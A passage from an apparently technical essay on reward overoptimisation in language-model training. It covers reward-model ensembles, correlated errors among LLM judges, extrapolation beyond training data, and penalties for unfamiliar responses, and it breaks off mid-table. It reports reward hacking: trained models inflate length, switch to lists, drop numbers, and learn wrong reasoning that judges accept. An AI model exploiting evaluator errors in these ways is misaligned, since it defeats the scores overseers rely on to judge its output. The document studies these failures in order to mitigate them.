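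The gold model is itself a reward model, so any error it shares with the proxies counts as correct. If the gold model also overrated length, the long, empty answer would look like a success. This weakness in the design matters especially for ensembles.

### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues used this design with open models. Their gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

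In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell as N grew when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell when they were averaged and the labels were noisy.

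In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced the decline in the gold score. To prevent it, Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2, which also limited the improvement. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, because training moved it towards responses on which the members disagreed. The variance grew by only about 20% when the model trained with a variance penalty, which suggests why the pessimistic rules helped.

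These results were encouraging, but randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for an ensemble because the errors have no consistent pattern for all five members to learn. Human annotators, however, often repeat the same mistake, such as preferring the longer answer.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to test whether ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning are different enough. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and their sample of training text. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per size for each task, so the researchers could compare five members from one pretraining run with five from different runs.

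On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed when choosing the best of 16 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run made the same choice 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40%.

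The scores of the winning summaries show selection-induced overestimation. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64, chosen by one of the largest models, scored 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from other models in the same pretraining run and 2.35 from models in different runs. The winner's score was therefore 0.53 too high when compared with scores from different runs, but only 0.25 too high when compared with scores from the same run. Models from the same run thus shared more than half of the error that the other runs revealed.

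Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the ensembles with a larger reward model, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the same human data. The table shows how often this model scored the summary selected from 64 higher than one the language model produced without selection. The reward models used for selection are the largest size in the ensembles, and selecting with a single one gave 85.3%.

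| Rule | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped under every rule, and the plain mean did best in both columns. With the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean for the pretraining ensemble, 73.1% to 72.1%. Pessimism may have mattered more for Coste and colleagues because their proxies were small, their labels were noisy, and they selected from up to 12,500 responses instead of 64.

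In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining ensembles. On the summarisation task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model. When averaging the rewards of five models, the score fell from −0.39 to −1.31 if the models differed in fine-tuning seed, and from −0.37 to −0.82 if they differed in pretraining seed.

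Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second evaluator, PaLM 2, which had never seen the preference data, and found more reward hacking with it than with the first. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models may share some of their errors, which would explain the difference. This suggests that tests with a gold model can make ensembles look better than they are.

Some failures appeared in every member of the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% for three members and for the ensemble, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, since a summary that makes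 fewer claims is less likely to contradict the post.

### What disagreement measures

Eisenstein and colleagues' results make sense if each member's error has two parts. Write member j's score for a response as

r_j = μ + c + u_j,

where μ is the true value, c is the error that all members share, and u_j is member j's private error. The average score is then r̄ = μ + c + ū, where ū is the average private error. Subtracting it from member j's score gives

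r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū.

Both the true value and the shared error cancel, so the variance of the scores depends only on private errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for both quantities. If the shared error and the private errors are all independent with mean zero,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = (k − 1)/k × Var(u).

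Adding members to the ensemble reduces the effect of private error but not of shared error. If both errors have variance 1, a single member's error has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five members lowers this to 1.10, and averaging infinitely many lowers it only to 1. With normal errors and a thousand equally good responses, the top response's score is too high by 4.6 for a single model, 3.5 for five models and 3.2 for an unlimited number.

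Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be recovered from the scores alone. Adding any amount to μ and subtracting the same from c leaves every score unchanged. Five scores of 2 could come from a good response that all the models judge correctly or from an empty one that they all overrate. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer.

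They summarise the dependence among members by an effective number of judges,

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. In one test, a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The real figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. Any noise in that judge's scores shifts all the measured errors together and so looks like shared error.

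#### When a variance penalty helps

Even for private errors, a variance penalty isn't always useful. If the private errors are normal with the same variance for every response, the mean and variance of the five scores are statistically independent. A response with widely spread scores is then no more likely to have an inflated mean than one with close scores, so the penalty only adds noise to the choice. Disagreement becomes informative when some responses have larger private errors than others, or when private errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. The fluke in the example is one of these enormous errors. It resembles the laboratory's rare malfunctions in an earlier section, where disagreement among five instruments that malfunction independently would usually reveal the fault.

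Afrin and Shihab found little difference between the rules in a test with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and five judges scored them. Only about 3% of the answers were correct. On 120 test problems, the plain mean selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the minimum and the variance-based alternatives, a difference of one problem. The best single judge selected one 7.5% of the time. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded. With so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage for pessimism.

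### Small ensembles

Five scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. For normal scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimate as √(2/(k − 1)) for k members. The error is 71% with five members and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 20% would take 51.

Selection makes the penalty less reliable because it favours responses whose variance happens to be underestimated. With five reward models, the estimated variance is less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. Among a thousand responses with large errors that the models don't share, about 90 will therefore appear much more reliable than they are and largely escape the penalty.

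The minimum has a similar weakness. If private errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and there is no shared error, all five scores are too high for one response in 32, so even the minimum is an overestimate. This would happen for about 31 responses in a thousand, and it would take 15 members to bring the chance of even one such case among the thousand below 5%. Coste and colleagues nevertheless found little difference between four members and five, although four did noticeably better than three. More members would mainly have reduced private error, which may no longer have been the main problem.

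### Cheaper substitutes

Training five full reward models takes about five times as much computing power as training one, and so does scoring every response with them. Several methods reduce the cost by sharing most of the network:

- Separate heads: one language model converts the response into a list of numerical features, and several small heads turn the features into scores.
- LoRA ensembles: each member adds its own small set of trainable weights to one large network whose original weights stay fixed.
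- Dropout: one model scores the response several times with different parts of its features randomly switched off.
- Bayesian last layer: a single head has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set.

A Bayesian last layer gives a standard deviation directly. For a response with feature vector z, the standard deviation is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H records how the features of the two responses differed in each training comparison. It is large when z points in a direction in which the training pairs hardly differed. According to Hahami and colleagues, computing it takes one run of the model and one additional matrix multiplication, and doesn't require estimating a variance from five scores.

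The savings come with more shared error. If the common network produces the same features for an empty answer and a thorough one, each head gives both answers the same score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds shared too many errors, and heads on a fixed network share more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless found that three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model, in a test with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against reward hacking than linear heads.

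*RewardUQ* compared all four methods, using Qwen 3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and three sets of human and machine preferences. Methods scored well if they assigned low uncertainty to correct predictions and high uncertainty to wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but separate heads did better than it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Separate heads and the Bayesian last layer worked much better on a network already trained to predict preferences than on a general one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that ensembles and dropout usually helped to identify reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets.

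*RewardUQ* tested the methods on a fixed benchmark, not on the output of a language model trained against them. A good score on the benchmark is limited evidence that a method will detect reward hacking, because Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models looked nearly identical on ordinary data and differed only after selection.

### An ensemble without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under the trained model, a response's implicit reward is β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Here π₀ and π are the response's probabilities before and after training, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Too much DPO training can make responses worse, just as too much optimisation against a reward model can.

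*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to copies of a language model. The comparisons are divided into L separate parts, and one copy is trained on each with a slightly pessimistic version of DPO. The combined system gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any copy gives it, after correcting for each copy's offset on that prompt. To sample exactly from this distribution, the system drafts a response from one copy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest corrected value divided by the drafting copy's corrected value. When the copies disagree strongly, it rejects most drafts and takes longer to answer.

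Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of prompts and responses, the data need to cover only the good policy one hopes to match, not every possible policy. Lower confidence bounds have the same advantage. The proof requires the number of copies, L, to be at least 3.5 × ln(XA²/δ), where X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For one prompt, a thousand possible responses and δ = 5%, L must be at least 59.

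In practice, two or three copies were enough to prevent a decline. Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model acts as judge. With DPO, the win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, whereas with their ensemble it rose and levelled off. For speed, they took the minimum at each token, which approximates the method in the proof. The table compares the best win rates with those of two other pessimistic versions of DPO.

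| Starting model | Ensemble | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

When the comparisons are divided among copies of the reward model, adding copies can make the results worse because each copy learns from fewer comparisons. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by training every copy on all the data. Separate data make the copies' sampling errors more independent, but all the copies still start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same source of preferences.

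The combined system is also unsuitable for further training because it has no single set of weights. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new responses.

### Panels of judges from different companies

Combining models from different developers is an obvious way to reduce shared error. Such a panel is easy to assemble now that many developers use general language models as judges instead of specially trained reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several evaluators to train a language model on school mathematics. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the language model learned patterns of wrong reasoning that most evaluators accepted.

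Better judges may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced an error shared by the judges into the language models trained on their verdicts. They taught two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges were too sceptical of answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve about such capitals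 that the language model answered correctly, but the judges' rejection of those answers was enough to make it refuse most such questions in later tests, including ones it had previously answered correctly.

Four judges from four laboratories tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers. After training, the two language models refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When Yue and Vance instead used the correct answers plus random rejections, matched to produce as many refusals overall, the losses were 19% and 50%.

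The judges' shared error here is an underestimate, so pessimism would make it worse. Under the minimum rule, an answer fails if any judge rejects it, so the panel would reject at least as many correct answers as it does by majority vote.

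## When selection leaves the range of the evidence

Models fitted to the same data can agree with one another and still all be wrong about options unlike any in the data. Strong selection tends to find such options, a problem called extremal divergence. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare regressional divergence to interpolation (predicting within the range of the data) and extremal divergence to extrapolation (predicting outside it). Extremal divergence worries them more because there may be no sign of it when optimisation is weak.

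### Two forms of extremal divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy comes from a model that is too simple for the far range. The proxy for an option s is

V(s) = μ(s) + e(s),

where μ(s) is the true value and e(s) is the error due to the simplification. This error is small for the options used to build the model but can be large elsewhere. The equation looks like the one for noise, but e(s) is a fixed property of the option, so scoring the option again gives the same error and averaging the scores doesn't reduce it. An analyst might, for example, fit a straight line to a curved relation because the curvature hardly matters in the observed range.

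In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some proxy value a:

μ = V + x if V ≤ a, and μ = V + y if V > a.

Here x and y are constants, and data from below a contain no information about y. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, and the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

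Suppose a = 3, x = 0 and y = −3. An option with a proxy value of 3 is worth 3, but one with a proxy value of 5 is worth 2. In this formula the target still rises with the proxy after the drop, so options with proxy values above 6 are again worth more than 3. Other breaks are worse because the target stops rising altogether.

### Two correlated quantities inside a disc

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example of how a limit on what is possible can produce such a break. The proxy and the target follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, except that no point can lie outside a large disc centred on zero. Suppose, for illustration, that both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the disc has a radius of 4. The limit then removes only about 0.3% of the points and barely changes the correlation.

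At a proxy value of u, the target must lie between −√(16 − u²) and +√(16 − u²). Without the disc, its average would be 0.8u. At u = 2, the upper limit is 3.5, well above the average of 1.6, so the disc has almost no effect. At u = 3.5, the upper limit is 1.9, below the 2.8 that the target would average without the disc. At u = 4, the target can only be 0.

| Proxy value | Points with a higher proxy value | Average target without the disc | Average target inside the disc |
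|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 47 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 2,100 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 1 in 2 billion | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Points near the edge are so rare that they can combine a very high proxy value with a low target value and leave the overall correlation intact. The point with the highest proxy value therefore has a good target value when chosen from a few thousand points, but a poor one when chosen from billions. Without the disc, the target would keep rising with the proxy, and the divergence would be purely regressional.

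### A fitted line far from its data

Suppose a company has 1,000 past options for which it knows both the proxy and the target. The proxy values V follow a standard normal distribution, and at a given V the target averages 0.5V with a residual standard deviation of 0.5. The slope of 0.5 is already a shrinkage factor. If the target and the noise each have a variance of 0.5, the proxy has a variance of 1, and the shrinkage formula gives s = 0.5 with a residual standard deviation of 0.5.

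The company now finds an option with a proxy value of 6. Shrinkage halves this to 3.0. The standard error of the fitted line at V is

0.5 × √((1 + V²)/1000),

which is 0.096 at V = 6. Subtracting two standard errors gives a lower bound of about 2.8 on the average target of such options. Even after allowing for the scatter of individual options around the line, the lower limit is about 2.0.

If the relation stops holding above 3, the true value may be 0. A margin would have to be 31 standard errors wide to cover that, while the Bonferroni correction for a million options gives a margin of only 5.3. Five lines fitted to five separate samples of this size would typically differ by about 0.1 at V = 6, so a penalty for ensemble disagreement would also be far too small.

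The data could hardly have shown the break. On average, 1.35 of the 1,000 observations lie above 3, and there is a 26% chance that none does. If the target declines steadily from 1.5 at V = 3 to 0 at V = 6, an observation at 3.2 would lie only 0.2 below the fitted line. If it drops to 0 at once, the same observation would lie 1.6 below the line, or 3.2 residual standard deviations. That is more suspicious, but a sample of 1,000 normally contains one or two residuals of that size by chance. Test data that the company had set aside would be similarly sparse above 3.

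A hundred times as many observations would include about 135 above 3, enough to reveal this break. But a break at 4.5 would then be just as hard to detect, because on average only a third of an observation would fall beyond it. The lower bound at V = 6 would also rise from 2.8 to 2.98, closer to the wrong answer.

Only about one ordinary option in a billion has a proxy value above 6. The best of a million averages 4.9, so best-of-N would rarely reach such values. Training can reach them because it changes the process that generates the options.

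### Three questions about an estimate

The company in this example needs to ask three separate questions:

- Is the estimate noisy?
- Is the noise model right?
- Does the fitted relation hold where the choice is made?

Shrinkage and lower confidence bounds deal with noise whose distribution is known. The laboratory with the faulty instrument had the wrong noise model. The company's estimate has little noise, and its noise model is right throughout the observed range, but the company makes the mistake of using the relation at 6, outside that range.

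The size of the noise is little help in answering the other two questions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a target with a standard deviation of 1 and a proxy that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A proxy value of 12 almost certainly means a target of 2, since the alternative is 22. The noise is ten times as large as the variation in the target, yet someone who knows its form can remove nearly all of it.

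Measuring again can sometimes distinguish noise from extremal divergence. If the laboratory retests an option that scored 6, the new score will probably be much lower, because the first one probably came from a malfunction. Measuring Robert Wadlow again would still have given 8′11″, because the first measurement was accurate. The usual relation between height and basketball ability did not apply to him. Measuring again doesn't detect every kind of regressional noise, though. Height also leaves out skill, and a second measurement of height wouldn't show how skilled a player is.

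Finding out whether the relation holds at extreme proxy values requires either observations at those values or knowledge of how the target arises. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and training a language model against it will then produce answers long past the point where length helps. They had seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

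Developers can collect new human comparisons on the trained model's own answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), where d measures the distance from the initial model. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal divergence. If the total distance d is covered in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

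d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Four rounds would therefore add 1.39βd to the score. The α term, which contains the effect of regressional divergence, stays the same. The calculation assumes that α and β don't change between rounds and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when k is large, but it still illustrates the difference between the two problems. New data help here because they come from the region that selection has reached.

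### When the relation bends gradually

Many relations have no definite breaking point. *Goodhart Taxonomy* mentions the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and more of it was good for people. Sugar is now plentiful and people eat too much of it, but the relation between sugar and health does not change at any particular amount.

Suppose the company's true relation is the line 0.5V minus a smooth curve that brings the true value at V = 6 down to 0. The curve is shaped so that a straight line fitted to the data still has a slope of 0.5. The company tests for curvature at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 observations, the test will almost certainly detect the curve if it is quadratic. The chance falls to about 65% if the curve is cubic and about 14% if it is of fourth degree, which is not much above the 5% rate of false alarms.

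In the quadratic case, the company can add a squared term to its model. The estimate at V = 6 will then average 0, with a standard error of 0.4, and the only remaining problem is noise. In the fourth-degree case, the curve looks like a straight line in the data, and the prediction at V = 6 fails just as it would with an abrupt break. So whether a gradual bend is a problem of noise or of extrapolation depends on how much of the bend is visible in the data. With 100,000 observations, even the fourth-degree curve would be easy to detect.

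The distinction still holds in this case, but the boundary depends on the amount of data and the strength of selection. At V = 3, the fourth-degree curve lowers the true value by only 0.08, from 1.50 to 1.42. A company that chose the best of a few hundred options would hardly notice this reduction.

### Models that widen their intervals

One could reply that the fault lies with the straight line, and that a more flexible model would report more uncertainty away from the data. Polynomials show that this is partly right. Suppose the company's 1,000 observations happen to show no curvature at all, so that every polynomial fitted to them predicts 3.0 at V = 6. These are the approximate lower bounds, again two standard errors below the estimate:

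| Fitted model | Lower bound at V = 2 | Lower bound at V = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.93 | 2.8 |
| Quadratic | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Cubic | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Fourth degree | 0.89 | −4.5 |

The choice of model hardly matters at V = 2 but determines the answer at V = 6. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) prove in general that conclusions depend more on the model the farther they lie from the data. They warn that a model can fit well and still lead to conclusions based largely on speculation. In a later exchange, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009), they conceded that their measures of this danger may be too cautious for a researcher whose assumptions about the form of the relation are correct. But observational data cannot test those assumptions.

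A Gaussian process is a more systematic form of the reply. It starts with a prior over functions, in which a formula called a kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. The correlation usually weakens as the inputs get farther apart. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024) recommend the method for social scientists in *Inference at the data's edge*. They point out that an ordinary regression's interval widens as the input moves away from the average, whether or not there are observations nearby. With the kernel they mainly use, a Gaussian process's prediction far from the data returns to the target's overall average, and its standard deviation equals that of the observed targets. For the company these are 0 and 0.7, so the lower bound at a distant proxy value would be about −1.4. The interval covers the true value of 0, and a company choosing by lower bounds would reject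 the option.

Cho and colleagues compared the Gaussian process method with linear regression and a decision-tree method in 1,000 simulations. The Gaussian process intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should where data were plentiful. Where data were lacking, they contained it more often than that, while the other two methods' intervals contained it too rarely. However, Cho and colleagues built the true functions from the same kind of smooth bumps that the Gaussian process assumes, so the simulations show how the method performs when its assumption is roughly right.

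Their study of handgun sales shows how much the assumption can matter. After a 2008 Supreme Court ruling on gun rights, background checks for handguns rose in Vermont. Many of the later figures were unexpectedly high if the earlier trend could only have continued in a straight line, but not if it could have curved upwards quadratically.

Some kernels don't even produce the wide interval. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, study the popular kernel exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. Functions drawn from this prior are so smooth that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. For n exact measurements on a line of length L, the variance anywhere on the line is at most

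2(√2 L/ℓ)^(2n)/n!,

compared with 1 before any measurements. If L = 4 and ℓ = 2, thirty measurements reduce it below 0.00001 everywhere, even if all thirty lie in the last quarter of the line. With noisy measurements the variance also falls to zero eventually, but the theorem gives no rate, so this is compatible with the wide intervals that Cho and colleagues found with the same kernel and a few hundred noisy observations. Estimating ℓ from the data doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Oates recommend rougher kernels from the Matérn family, for which the variance at a point can approach zero only if there are measurements arbitrarily close to it.

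A Matérn kernel widens the interval, but the interval's width still depends on a prior the company has to choose. If targets have varied by about 0.7, a prior on that scale assigns almost no probability to a value of −20, however far the option is from the data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found a related limit when they added a flexible Gaussian process error term to a simple physical model. Predictions within the range of the data became correct, but the analysis recovered the model's true parameters only if the prior on the error term was realistic.

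Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable outside the range of the data. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) propose assuming that the function's slope, or a higher derivative, is no more extreme outside the data than inside. From this they derive upper and lower bounds that usually move further apart with distance from the data. But if the slope is 0.5 throughout the company's data, the assumption requires it to be 0.5 everywhere else too, which rules out the break and makes both bounds equal to 3.0 at V = 6.

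## Penalising unfamiliar responses

The company in the previous section could not learn from its data what an option with a proxy value of 6 was worth, but it could see that it had never dealt with such an option and turn it down for that reason. Developers of language models can similarly penalise responses for being far from ordinary ones. A reward model is usually most accurate on ordinary responses, and its score becomes more uncertain as a response gets further from them. Developers can apply this penalty without knowing where the relation between score and quality breaks down, so this form of pessimism has the best chance of working against extremal divergence.

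### Limiting the shift away from ordinary responses

Suppose that quality and scores both run from 0 to 1. One response in 400 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the reward model scores the rest correctly, all below 1. Best-of-10 sampling returns a worthless response about 2.5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 92% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reduce this damage by restricting how far selection can change the probabilities of responses. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) the probability after selection. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses, which is 1/400 in the example, so ε = 0.05. Selection multiplies the probability of y by π(y)/π₀(y), and the average of this factor over the selected responses is

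C = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected responses is at most ε√C, where C is 1 without selection and about N/2 for best-of-N. The bound is therefore 0.11 for best-of-10 and 1.1 for best-of-1,000. The latter is uninformative when errors can't exceed 1.

The method chooses π to maximise

average score − β(C − 1)/2,

where (C − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This works like a lower confidence bound, but for a whole distribution of responses. Since ε√C is never more than βC/2 + ε²/2β, the average quality is at least the penalised score minus a constant that is the same for every π. Maximising the penalised score therefore maximises a lower bound on quality.

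The bound holds wherever the errors lie and whatever causes them, including an abrupt break, as long as ε is small. Developers can check that ε is small using ordinary responses, because quality has a limited range. If they examine 1,000 of these responses and find none that the reward model badly overrates, they can be 95% confident that it badly overrates fewer than 0.3% of them. Unlike the company's margin, this method doesn't assume that a fitted line is right everywhere.

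### The sampling rule

Setting the derivative of the penalised score to zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r(y) is the score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule never returns a response that scores below λ. Above λ, the factor rises in a straight line with the score, not exponentially as under a KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, the chi-squared rule can make a response at most 11 times as likely as before, compared with 22,000 times for a KL penalty of the same weight. In the example, worthless responses would make up at most 2.75% of the output under the chi-squared rule.

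The table shows how often each method returns each of five responses that the base model gives equally often.

| Score | Best-of-N, large N | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Developers can apply the rule without retraining the language model. They draw N responses and use the scores to estimate λ. They then go through responses one by one, accept each with a probability proportional to r(y) − λ (or zero if that is negative), and return the first one they accept. For the third column of the table, this takes 3.5 responses on average. Drawing more responses makes the estimate of λ more precise but doesn't push the choice further towards the highest scores.

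### When best-of-N falls short

A method's loss depends on the model it is compared with. Let C* be the value of C, relative to the base model, for a better model that one hopes to match. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss of less than about ε√C*/4, and that the chi-squared rule with the right β comes within a constant factor of this bound.

Best-of-N can do much worse because a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response but also exposes the choice to more of the reward model's errors. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.001, the loss is around 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring the other factors.

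This happens when C* is small but the better model makes a few responses far more likely. Suppose 99.9% of the better model's output is responses it gives twice as often as the base model, and the other 0.1% is responses it gives 1,000 times as often. The average factor is about 3, but the largest is 1,000. If the largest factor is also small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. This is often the case for problems with right and wrong answers. A model that differs from the base model only in never giving wrong answers raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the average and largest factors are equal.

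The chi-squared rule also comes with a guarantee about drawing more responses. For a fixed β, once N is somewhat larger than 1/β, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C* + βC* + ε²/β,

which does not depend on N. Results can still get worse as N grows if they were better than this to begin with, but they can't fall below the guaranteed level. Best-of-N has no such floor. The best β is about ε/√C*, and since developers rarely know either quantity, they have to tune it.

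Huang and colleagues tested both methods with a budget of 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows the relative change in the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open language model, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). OASST was the smallest of the four reward models they tried and ARMO the largest.

| Task and reward model | Chi-squared rule | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | +4% | −12% |
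| MATH, OASST | +10% | −20% |
| GSM8K, ARMO | +53% | +64% |
| MATH, ARMO | +91% | +102% |

The penalty prevented the harm from the weak reward model but also reduced the benefit from the good one. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, since Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. Even so, many of the differences they found with other language models were not statistically significant.

### Choosing at random from the top

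In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) later questioned whether average quality was the right standard. They used the win rate instead, which is how often the selected response is better than an ordinary one. They proved that, by this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse. Each win or loss counts the same however large the difference in quality, so a few extremely good or bad responses have little influence. The win rate therefore suits a writing assistant better than a system whose rare bad answers could be dangerous.

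Best-of-N still deteriorates when N is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the top 1/M by score. No response can then become more than about M times as likely as it was before selection. With M = 10 and 1,000 responses, the rule picks from the 100 highest-scoring. In the earlier example, about 2.5 of those 100 would be worthless, so the rule would return a worthless response 2.5% of the time, compared with 92% for best-of-1,000. Drawing a million responses would leave the figure at 2.5%. But when the reward model is reliable, the rule beats an ordinary response less often than best-of-N does. With a perfect reward model, it does so 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000.

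### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

These rules distinguish between responses only by score, so they treat a strange response that exploits the reward model just like an excellent answer with the same score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates how unfamiliar each response is. It penalises unfamiliar responses by reversing a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a program for exploring situations it can't yet predict.

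The method has three steps:

- Record the reward model's internal features, taken from its tenth layer, for a large number of ordinary responses.
- Train a second, smaller network to predict those features from the same text. This requires no human judgements and no correct answers.
- For each new response, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score.

The prediction error should be small for text like the training examples and large for unusual text. Unlike a penalty for ensemble disagreement, this method needs only one reward model. It can also penalise unusual responses on which every member of an ensemble would make the same error.

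Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on a language model's answers to GSM8K problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the accuracy when selecting from 512 responses, with the best accuracy at any number of responses in brackets.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
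|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
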